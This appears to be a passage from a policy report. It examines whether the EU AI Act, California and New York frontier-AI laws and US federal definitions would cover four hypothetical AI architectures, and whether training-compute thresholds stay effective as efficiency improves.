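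The Act also has a stricter class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Membership depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as abilities at least equal to those of the leading general-purpose models. If the most advanced models are LLMs, this comparison is hard to make, because the planner could run a chemistry laboratory but could not write even simple text, and the Act does not explain how to weigh one ability against the other. The planner's 10^26 FLOP exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25, so it would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but only if it first qualified as a general-purpose AI model.

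Jurisdictions even differ in which operations they count towards training compute. Article 3(67) of the EU AI Act covers only floating-point operations, while California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations". A developer who trained a model mainly in integer arithmetic would have to include that work in California but could argue that it didn't count in the EU.

### "Foundation model" and "frontier model"

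California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A foundation model must meet three conditions, and each might exclude at least one of the test systems.

It must be "trained on a broad data set". The planner's video and robot data should qualify. The low-compute learner may have learned only from a stream of experience that its maker did not store, which is not a dataset in the ordinary sense. A court could reasonably decide that whatever a system learns from is its dataset, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

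The model must also be "designed for generality of output". This fits an LLM, whose text can be an essay, a program or a recipe. The planner produces only plans and movements. These serve many ends, but it is unclear whether that makes the output general. The same law describes outputs broadly, as things that can influence physical or virtual environments, which helps the case for including the planner. The word "designed" could also cause difficulty, because a firm might set out to build a warehouse robot and find that it had learned much more. A foundation model must also be adaptable to many distinctive tasks. The planner, the low-compute learner and the continual learner would pass, but the separate parts of the composite system would not.

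At exactly 10^26 operations, the planner would not be a frontier model under California's law, which requires more than that. If the law did cover it, some of the duties would fit badly. For example, developers must publish the languages that a frontier model supports, and the planner supports none.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's original RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It did not require general output, so the planner would have qualified if its compute cost was high enough. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's conditions. The shared definition makes compliance easier, but the doubt about "generality of output" now applies in New York too.

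### Models and systems

In ordinary technical use, a model is the trained network and a system is the finished product built around it, with an interface, tools, memory and perhaps several models. The AI Act also distinguishes the two, though it does not define "AI model". A recital, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own.

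The composite system can do general work, but under the Act it would be neither a general-purpose AI model nor a general-purpose AI system. None of its parts is general, so none is a general-purpose AI model. The whole product is an AI system, but Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one "based on a general-purpose AI model", and the composite system contains no such model. The company that assembled it would have duties only if somebody put it to a use that the Act regulates.

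The AI Office could reply that a fixed assembly, sold as one product, is itself a model. Many LLMs already contain many sub-networks and a router that chooses among them, and people still treat each LLM as one model. But developers normally train those sub-networks together, whereas different firms may have made the parts of the composite system years apart. The AI Office's argument is plausible, but a court would probably have to settle it.

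California law avoids this difficulty, perhaps by accident. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, so a whole composite system can count as a model. But to be covered, the model must also have been trained on a broad dataset, and nobody trained the composite system as a whole. Even if all the training runs could be added together, it would take more than a thousand parts to pass 10^26 operations.

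For the continual learner, the question is whether it stays the same model as its weights change. The Commission's guidelines treat later work by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so these changes would not create a new model. A customer's position is less clear. Under the guidelines, somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the continual learner, that is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 26 of the data-centre chips described earlier running for a year. A large company could reach this threshold through normal use, without deciding to modify the model.

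The Act's rules for AI systems already cover learning after release. If the provider of a high-risk system planned the changes and described them in the initial assessment, they do not count as a substantial modification requiring a new assessment. This works for a system that adjusts within known limits, but it would help little with one that might learn an unrelated skill from a customer.

### Results for the four test systems

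The table assumes that the planner's training used slightly more than 10^26 operations and that the continual learner works in language. The quoted words determine whether each definition covers the system.

| Definition | Video-trained planner | Low-compute learner | Continual learner | Composite system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "artificial intelligence" | Covered: "decisions" | Covered, slight doubt: "human-defined objectives" | Covered | Covered: "machine-based system" |
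| EU "AI system" | Covered: "decisions" | Covered | Covered: "adaptiveness after deployment" | Covered: "machine-based system" |
| EU "general-purpose AI model" | Probably covered: "significant generality" | Covered once on the market: "including" | Covered | Doubtful, probably not: "AI model" |
| Commission's criterion | Not met: no language, image or video output | Not met: below 10^23 FLOP | Met | Not met: every part below 10^23 FLOP |
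| California and New York "foundation model" | Doubtful: "generality of output" | Doubtful: "data set" | Covered | Doubtful: "trained" |
| California and New York "frontier model" | Doubtful, for the same reason | Not covered: too little compute | Not covered at release; doubtful later: "the developer applies" | Not covered: too little compute |

The last doubt about the continual learner is whether its later learning would count toward the states' computation totals. The states include later training that "the developer applies" to an existing model, but it is uncertain whether the developer applies the training when a system learns from its customers' work. The question would arise only after the system had used about a hundred times its original training compute.

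The EU AI Act does better on these tests than the state laws, and much better than the guidelines that interpret it. It is weak on the composite system. It would cover the low-compute learner, but the AI Office would have to find that system before it could apply the Act.

### The renaming order

Trump's Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged. It gives the new term the meaning that section 9401(3) gives to "artificial intelligence", until a later presidential action or an Act of Congress replaces it.

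The order also instructed the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose legislative language for a new definition within 60 days. His proposal must assess whether the new definition should "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the old one, and it must reflect the capabilities described at the start of the order. According to the order's opening, today's frontier systems do far more than imitate parts of human intelligence, and they amplify human ingenuity.

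A definition based on capabilities could work quite well after an architecture shift, since it would apply however developers had built the system. But officials cannot test for "amplifying human ingenuity". And if Congress replaced the old definition with one that covered only very powerful systems, the law would no longer cover the early, weak versions of a new method. According to Mondaq, the proposal would probably affect statutes that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. A narrow definition might then leave NIST with less legal basis to study a new method when studying it would be most useful. Congress could avoid this by adding a second category and keeping the old one.

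The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal, but the order only requires Kratsios to send one to the President, and he may have done that privately. In late November, Trump was still focused on the name. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports his claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory.

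### Who can change the definitions, and how fast

The Commission can revise its guidelines on its own. It opened a public consultation on the current ones on 22 April 2025 and published them about three months later. It could add "plans and physical actions" to the list of outputs in one sentence, and nothing in Article 3(63) prevents this.

The article itself is harder to change, because the Commission has to propose an amendment and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to agree. They can act quickly, as they did with the Digital Omnibus, which became law less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But the Omnibus had strong support, because one of its main effects was to postpone duties that companies and several governments wanted delayed.

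In California only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of this power among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. At that pace, a change recommended in January 2027 could pass in the autumn and would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately.

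This periodic review would be of limited use if AI architecture changed. It covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not that of "foundation model", where most of the doubts arise. The department must consider how to keep "frontier model" applicable to foundation models at the frontier, which assumes that the frontier will consist of foundation models. It must also favour definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. These aims are reasonable, but they favour things that are easy to count, such as computation. The legislature did recognise part of the problem, finding that models from smaller companies may become catastrophically dangerous and that new legislation may then be needed.

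New York's review will be broader but will start later. From January 2028, the office in charge must report every year and may recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act. By the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the state's switch to California's definition took only 80 days, from introduction in January 2026 to signature in March. But the governor had already negotiated the change with lawmakers when she signed the original act, so the difficult part was done before the bill was introduced.

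Changing the federal statutory definition of "artificial intelligence" would take an Act of Congress. The order lets a later presidential action change what "Super Intelligence" means for the executive branch, which could happen in a day, but this would not change the definition in existing statutes.

### Gene editing as a precedent

Plant breeding is a case where rules depended on a technique and the technique then changed. The EU and the United States wrote their rules on genetically modified crops when modification usually meant inserting a gene from another organism. CRISPR, introduced as a gene-editing tool in 2012, lets breeders alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without leaving any foreign gene in it.

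The EU's Directive 2001/18 broadly defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which at the time mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. A small CRISPR edit is also a mutation, so many breeders expected the exemption to apply. On 25 July 2018, in case C-528/16, the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. As a result, a plant with one chosen mutation needed full authorisation, even though plants with thousands of random mutations did not.

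In April 2021 a Commission study concluded that the law was not fit for some of the new techniques. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025. The deal came more than seven years after the judgment and 13 years after CRISPR, and under the proposal the rules would not apply until two years after entering into force.

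In the United States the opposite happened. The Department of Agriculture's 1987 rules covered an engineered plant if the genetic material, or the means of inserting it, came from a plant pest. They covered most early products because breeders often used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. The lawn-care company Scotts used a gene gun instead to make a herbicide-tolerant grass, and in 2011 the department accepted that its rules did not apply. In 2016 it reached the same conclusion about a mushroom that Yinong Yang, a plant scientist at Penn State, had edited with CRISPR to resist browning. The department withdrew two proposed reforms before it finished new rules in May 2020. A federal court struck down the new rules in December 2024, restoring the 1987 approach.

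So one change of technique left European law too strict, in the Commission's own view, and left a gap in American law. Under the Commission's AI criterion, the video-trained planner is like the mushroom, because it does what the rules are concerned with but lacks the feature that officials check for. The American gap may have done little harm, since a mushroom that stays white is hardly dangerous, but a gap that exempted the planner could matter a great deal. The European experience also shows that broad definitions have drawbacks. Under a broad definition of AI, a small firm with a general but fairly weak learning system would have to produce the same basic documentation as a large developer.

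Canada avoided both outcomes by regulating plants with novel traits, whatever method produced them. It did not have to change the law for CRISPR, though breeders had to wait until 2023 for clear guidance on edited plants. Article 3(63) resembles the Canadian approach, since it depends on what a model can do. The Commission's 2021 proposal instead defined AI by a list of techniques in an annex, which the Commission could have updated, but legislators later dropped the list.

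Fixing the legal definition took so long in plant breeding mainly because people disagreed about whether edited crops should have special rules at all. It would be easy to write a sentence that brings the planner under the Commission's criterion, but that sentence would impose new duties on a company that had just spent heavily on training and would have good reason to fight the change. The change would therefore probably take longer than the Omnibus, which mostly gave companies more time.

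## Training-compute thresholds when less compute is needed

Legal definitions of AI cover far more developers than a regulator could supervise, so legislators in Europe and America added compute thresholds to pick out the few who need close attention. A threshold works as long as dangerous systems need a lot of compute, which has been true of LLMs so far but may not be true of their successors.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

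President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), but California and New York later adopted the same threshold. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. A developer whose general-purpose model passes it must notify the AI Office within two weeks and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

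*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for measuring training compute. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it from its own records without seeing the model. The measure is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model, whereas a benchmark score can be lowered on purpose without losing the ability. Compute also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, so universities and most start-ups fall below the thresholds. At the same rate, training the low-compute learner would cost about $7,000.

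Training compute is only indirectly connected to danger. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They therefore want it used only as a first filter, to determine which developers must report and run tests. The test results should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. The EU already regulates online platforms this way, using a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which platforms must assess their risks.

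Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, doubts that training compute is a good proxy for ability. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, argues that better data, later fine-tuning and new architectures can all raise ability without more training compute. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights that did worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion and was released seven months later. The gap in compute was smaller than the gap in size, because Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. By the 6 × N × D rule, Falcon used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10^23. Llama still did better with about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's point.

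Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. It is acceptable for a filter to flag some harmless models, since the tests that follow will clear them. This is a good answer for harmless models that are flagged, but it doesn't help with dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because nobody is then obliged to test them. A way of building AI with less compute would mostly produce errors of the second kind.

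### Gradual gains in efficiency

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor g every year, then a capability that needs C₀ today will need C₀ / g^t after t years. It has fallen tenfold when g^t = 10, which gives

t = log 10 / log g

| Yearly gain (g) | Tenfold fall | Hundredfold fall | Thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
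| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The low end comes from researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends. They used more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute a model needed to reach a given prediction error on the same test texts. The requirement halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which puts g between 1.8 and 5.3.

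Higher estimates usually start from scores on capability tests. The researcher finds the smallest training run that had reached a given score by each date and fits a line to the decline in compute. This method captures improvements that prediction error misses, such as better training in the later stages. But it also includes what small models gained from training on large models' answers, without counting the compute used to train the large models.

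Such trend lines often rest on few models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, fitted them to the cost of running a standard set of tests. The median decline was 73-fold a year. A weighted average was about 32,000-fold, but dropping a single score level reduced it to 27-fold. These figures concern the cost of using models, not training them, but they show how much one choice can change such an estimate.

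Training efficiency cannot have improved 60-fold a year for long. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and came out in March 2023. If the compute needed to match it had fallen 60-fold every year since, one data-centre chip could now train an equally good model in about four hours. With a 3-fold fall each year, training that model would now take about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and with a 6-fold fall, about 3 × 10^22.

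Few people today worry about a model that only matches GPT-4, so it is more useful to ask how long a threshold would keep covering a dangerous ability. Suppose such an ability first appears in a training run of 10^27 FLOP. At a yearly gain of g = 3, developers could get it from less than 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years, and from less than 10^25 after 4.2 years. A lower threshold would therefore cover the ability for longer, by an amount that depends on g.

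The same would happen with the video-trained planner. Once the compute needed fell tenfold, its maker or a competitor could build an equally good planner with 10^25 FLOP, and the European presumption would not apply to it. It is unclear how soon this would happen, because the estimates above come from text and might not hold for video and robot data. The other three test systems are below both thresholds from the start, so a slow decline in the compute needed would not change their status.

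### Compute spent on use

Developers can also spend computation after training, while the finished model works on a task, as they do with reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that this could break the whole approach of thresholds based on training. He uses a rule of thumb in which every tenfold increase is one order of magnitude:

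effective orders = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of use

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that spends 10,000 times the usual computation on each answer would perform almost like one trained with 10^27 (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). It would still be below every threshold in force. Legislators can't easily fix this by also counting the computation used to answer, because the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, and the same model would then count as dangerous for a customer with a large budget and harmless for everyone else. Ord suggests lowering the training threshold for models that have learned to reason at length, but admits that this makes the threshold more complicated and less clear.

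Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who was not writing on its behalf, tested the argument on published benchmark results. Models with more training compute scored higher at every level of token use, and scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every period. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. The difference is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate as 1.4.

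The two hardly disagree about the rate, since Ord's factor of 0.7 implies that it takes 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude more compute in use to replace each order of magnitude of training compute. They disagree about how far this substitution can go. The benchmark evidence on that question is weaker than it seems, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent and so the curve has to flatten somewhere. Somebody searching a large program for security flaws has no such ceiling and can check each find by trying it out. Ord says that tasks with checkable answers gain most from extra compute in use, but Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models often gain more from it on hard tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI models, with nine times the training compute, gained about five times as much per extra token.

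Ord also describes a less direct route, in which developers use the extra computation to make training data. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. A network that could judge positions without looking ahead played 25,000 games against itself with the help of a long search. The developers trained the network to predict the search's results, then repeated the cycle with the stronger network. Ruiloba Portilla finds this route harder to dismiss because the cost of generating good worked answers is falling quickly, but public data do not show whether any company runs such a cycle with LLMs.

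A recital to the EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release as training compute, so the Act covers at least part of the work of making training data. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that regulators should leave out everything after pre-training, because the later stages usually added only about 1 per cent more compute. That advice is outdated now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Computation while a model is in use is a clearer gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, Biden's order and the emerging British approach and found that none attaches a duty to such computation.

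Caputo expects wider consequences once developers reach the "pretraining frontier", his term for the most they can achieve by scaling up pre-training alone with the resources available. Until then, officials can watch the few companies that can afford the largest runs. After that, he expects more companies to compete using more varied methods, so officials would no longer have a short list of companies to watch. He also thinks the EU's compute figure will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office needs some way to decide which models to look at first. He wrote in early 2025, when several laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their largest runs. Developers have not given up on large runs since then, so the frontier has limited them less than he feared, but his account of how officials use the figure still seems right.

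The composite system is the extreme case of this shift. Its parts took little compute to train, and nearly all its ability comes from running them together. No training-compute threshold counts the compute used to run them.

The continual learner keeps training while it is in use. It starts at 10^24 FLOP, so it would need nine times that amount in further training to reach 10^25. If its developer pools the experience of all customers and trains one shared version on 1,000 data-centre chips, this takes about 260 days. If 1,000 customers each train their own copy on a single chip, each copy needs about 700 years, although the total computing power is the same. The recital refers to methods applied before deployment, so the developer could also argue that none of the later learning counts.

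### A method that needs a thousandth of the compute

A regulator can keep up with gradual efficiency gains by lowering the threshold every year or two. But a new method could cut the compute needed to a thousandth with its first release, leaving no time to adjust the threshold. LLM developers would take more than six years to get that far at a threefold reduction each year. Steven Byrnes's guess about brain-like AI implies a reduction of this size, and the low-compute learner needs only a thousandth of the European threshold.

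If the Commission noticed the learner and moved the threshold below 10^22 FLOP, the strictest class of duties would cover any general-purpose model whose final training run cost more than about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The AI Office would have to supervise student projects, and the threshold would no longer filter anything. Lowering it more quickly would not help, because no single number separates dangerous systems from harmless ones if one method can do with 10^22 FLOP what another needs 10^26 to do. Even the international agreement proposed by MIRI's technical governance team, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22, would leave the learner exactly at the approval threshold.

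Legislators could set a different compute threshold for each method. Cohere notes that Biden's order had a threshold of 10^23 operations for models using biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general one. But such models already existed when officials chose the number. Legislators would not know how to describe a method that nobody has published, or how much compute it needs.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute would become a poorer measure, or useless, if something replaced deep learning. They expect this to happen gradually but offer little evidence, and the scaling laws that support the thresholds describe only deep learning. Still, they could be right if early versions of a new method run on large clusters, as the critic of Byrnes's forecast expects. Developers whose training runs passed 10^25 FLOP would then have to notify the AI Office, provided the model met the legal definition,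 and officials would get to know the method before it could run on much less compute.

A new paradigm could still require a lot of training compute. The planner differs from an LLM as much as the learner does, but its training run is well above the European compute threshold, so only the wording of the definitions could exempt it.

### Whether discovery needs large computers

Defenders of compute thresholds can also argue that finding a new method may take many large experiments, even if using it takes little compute. The inventors would then probably be companies with big data centres, and regulators already know who those companies are.

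*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments. About half the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 LLM, or with only eight H100 chips. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single modern data-centre chip could repeat them in just over a day.

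Barnett acknowledges that the totals leave out a good deal. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and many ideas became convincing only after other researchers had tried them at a larger scale. He also could not include what companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish. For innovations that needed a measurable amount of compute, the total rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

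The choice of innovations matters more than any of this to the question of a change in architecture. Nearly all of the 36 are improvements to LLMs, such as better ways to split text into tokens or to spread work over many chips. Only the transformer resembles a new paradigm. We can't tell from a single case how much compute the next one will need, though the transformer does show that a very important idea can come from a very small experiment.

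So the discovery argument gives thresholds little support. If large companies find the new method, regulators will know whom to ask, but the experiments will probably be far too small to reach a threshold that triggers a duty. A company might also use thousands of LLM agents to search for new designs, which could take an enormous amount of computation, but nearly all of it would go to running models rather than training them. Officials might notice such a search if they monitored chips instead of training runs, but that would be a different policy from a training-compute threshold.

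### Europe's unchanged figure

The EU is a good test of whether a government keeps its threshold up to date, because the law requires it to. Article 51(3) of the AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do so by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to object. However, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Article 51(3) contains no formula or fixed date for a review.

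It also doesn't settle which way the figure should move. Legislators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. To keep covering the same abilities, if the compute needed for them fell threefold a year, the figure would have to drop to about 4 × 10^23 by the end of 2026. To cover only the largest models, whose training compute was growing about fourfold a year according to Heim and Koessler, it would have to rise to about 6 × 10^26. After three years, the two answers differ by a factor of more than 1,700.

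The debate in 2026 was mainly about the growing number of models above the threshold. Developers seldom publish their training compute, but Epoch AI estimated that just over 30 models had passed 10^25 by mid-2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and several EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

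A higher threshold would let the AI Office spend its time on fewer, more capable models. It would also cover a given ability for less time, 2.1 years instead of 4.2 in the earlier example. The planner, at exactly 10^26, would no longer be above the threshold.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The same note lowered the priority of work on other criteria for systemic risk. That makes sense for an understaffed office facing a rush of large LLMs, but it would need those other criteria for a system that uses little compute.

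The threshold does not seem to have changed so far. The official text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Digital Omnibus did not amend the article. Enforcement therefore began on 2 August with a figure from 2023. Even if the Commission had adopted a new threshold in August, it could not normally have applied before November.

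### Limits on exported supercomputers

The United States has much longer experience with a legal limit on computing power. During the Cold War it began to require licences to export powerful computers, because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. From 1991 it measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The table shows the level above which an American company needed a licence to sell to a civilian customer in a middle group of countries that included China and Russia.

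| Announced | Limit |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | New metric: 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| 2014 | 8 weighted teraflops |
| 2018 | 29 weighted teraflops |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years. Ordinary business computers kept reaching the old level, and manufacturers complained that they needed a licence for equipment that foreign competitors sold freely. Congress slowed the increases for a time by requiring the President, from late 1997, to wait 180 days before a higher level for certain notifications took effect. It later cut the wait to 60 days.

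Replacing the metric took longer than changing the threshold. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the control system ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many uncontrolled machines into one powerful cluster. The Commerce Department kept MTOPS for more than five years after that. The new metric counts high-precision floating-point operations and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, the type used in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 for others. It describes a machine better than MTOPS did, but a buyer can still build a cluster from machines below the limit.

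American officials raised the limit five times between July 1999 and January 2002, which suggests that governments can adjust a threshold gradually. But manufacturers wanted those increases, and the European debate of 2026 was also mostly about relief for developers. To cover systems trained with less compute, a government would have to lower its threshold, and it would meet the same resistance as it would if it widened the legal definition.

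Export officials also had an easier task in one respect, because they could look up how fast the next generation of chips would be and plan for it. The maker of an AI system that needed little compute to train would publish no schedule of its advances, and its machines would look like anyone else's.

More recent controls on AI chips show how quickly a company can adapt to a published limit. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions with slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on link speed and added one on processing power per unit of chip area. The department needed only a year because it could buy the new chips and measure them. To correct a training threshold in the same way, a regulator would first have to find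 out that somebody had trained a dangerous model below it.

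## Legal triggers that do not depend on compute

A trigger is the condition that brings a legal duty into force. Triggers that don't count training operations can depend on how much money a developer spends or earns, an authority's decision to designate an individual model, test results, or the kind of work someone does. Legislators have adopted or proposed versions of all of these, but often only as additions to a compute threshold.

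### Spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose attaching legal duties to companies instead of models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that officials without technical training can follow a budget more easily than a training method.

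They compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, because one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. It regulates medicines one by one, because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. Some dangers from AI, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret, also don't depend on a particular model. If the secret were the low-compute learner's training method, a thief would need only about $7,000 of computing to use it.

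A law about models also has to define when a changed model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a company to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capability in any system it is training, storing or running. This would suit the continual learner, which never stops changing. It would also help with the composite system if one large company had assembled it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a powerful agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, which might be dangerous only when combined.

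A developer could try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, such as the common control tests in banking regulation, and that an attempt would be obvious among so few firms. They think duties on the largest developers would still be necessary if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models behind the frontier, but they admit that they have no very good answer for other developers.

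The spending trigger applies early because planned spending is enough to meet it, and it leaves officials little discretion beyond checking accounts. It relies on the most dangerous research staying expensive. The sample wording refers to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" and to extensive datasets, so a rich company with a very different method could argue that its spending didn't count. Legislators could prevent this by leaving those words out.

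### Revenue tests

California and New York place their heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, and have trained a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because developers must meet both conditions, the revenue test only narrows the laws' coverage. A company with $100 billion in revenue would have no duties under either law if its training method were efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold.

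*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a federal draft of June 2026 that combined the same two conditions. The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, changed the financial test in the bill they introduced in July. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, all of which start from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

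| Tier | Money over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months |
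| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification body |

A total of $1 billion spread evenly over 36 months is about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The lower revenue test would cover a laboratory funded mainly by investors, which a $500 million test would miss. A laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

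The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Officials must review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. If those gains made smaller training runs dangerous, officials could only leave the compute threshold unchanged and ask Congress to act.

### Designation in the EU

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, having regard to seven criteria in Annex XIII:

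- the number of weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks and how autonomous it is
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

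The low-compute learner would look harmless on the criteria that measure size, but unusual on adaptability and autonomy. The annex doesn't say how to weigh the criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion. Under Article 52, the developer can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision.

The European Commission appears never to have used this power. Its guidance, as of April 2026, explained designation but gave no example, and there has been no sign of a designation since. The Commission has had little need for the power, because the models that worry it most have generally passed the compute threshold anyway.

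The Commission also postponed work that would have made the power easier to use. Its February note gave lower priority to the criteria for designation, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). This probably refers to a delegated act to specify or update Annex XIII, which Article 52 allows and the Commission does not seem to have published. The existing annex remains in force, so the Commission could still designate a model now, but it would have to work out how to apply the criteria during its first case.

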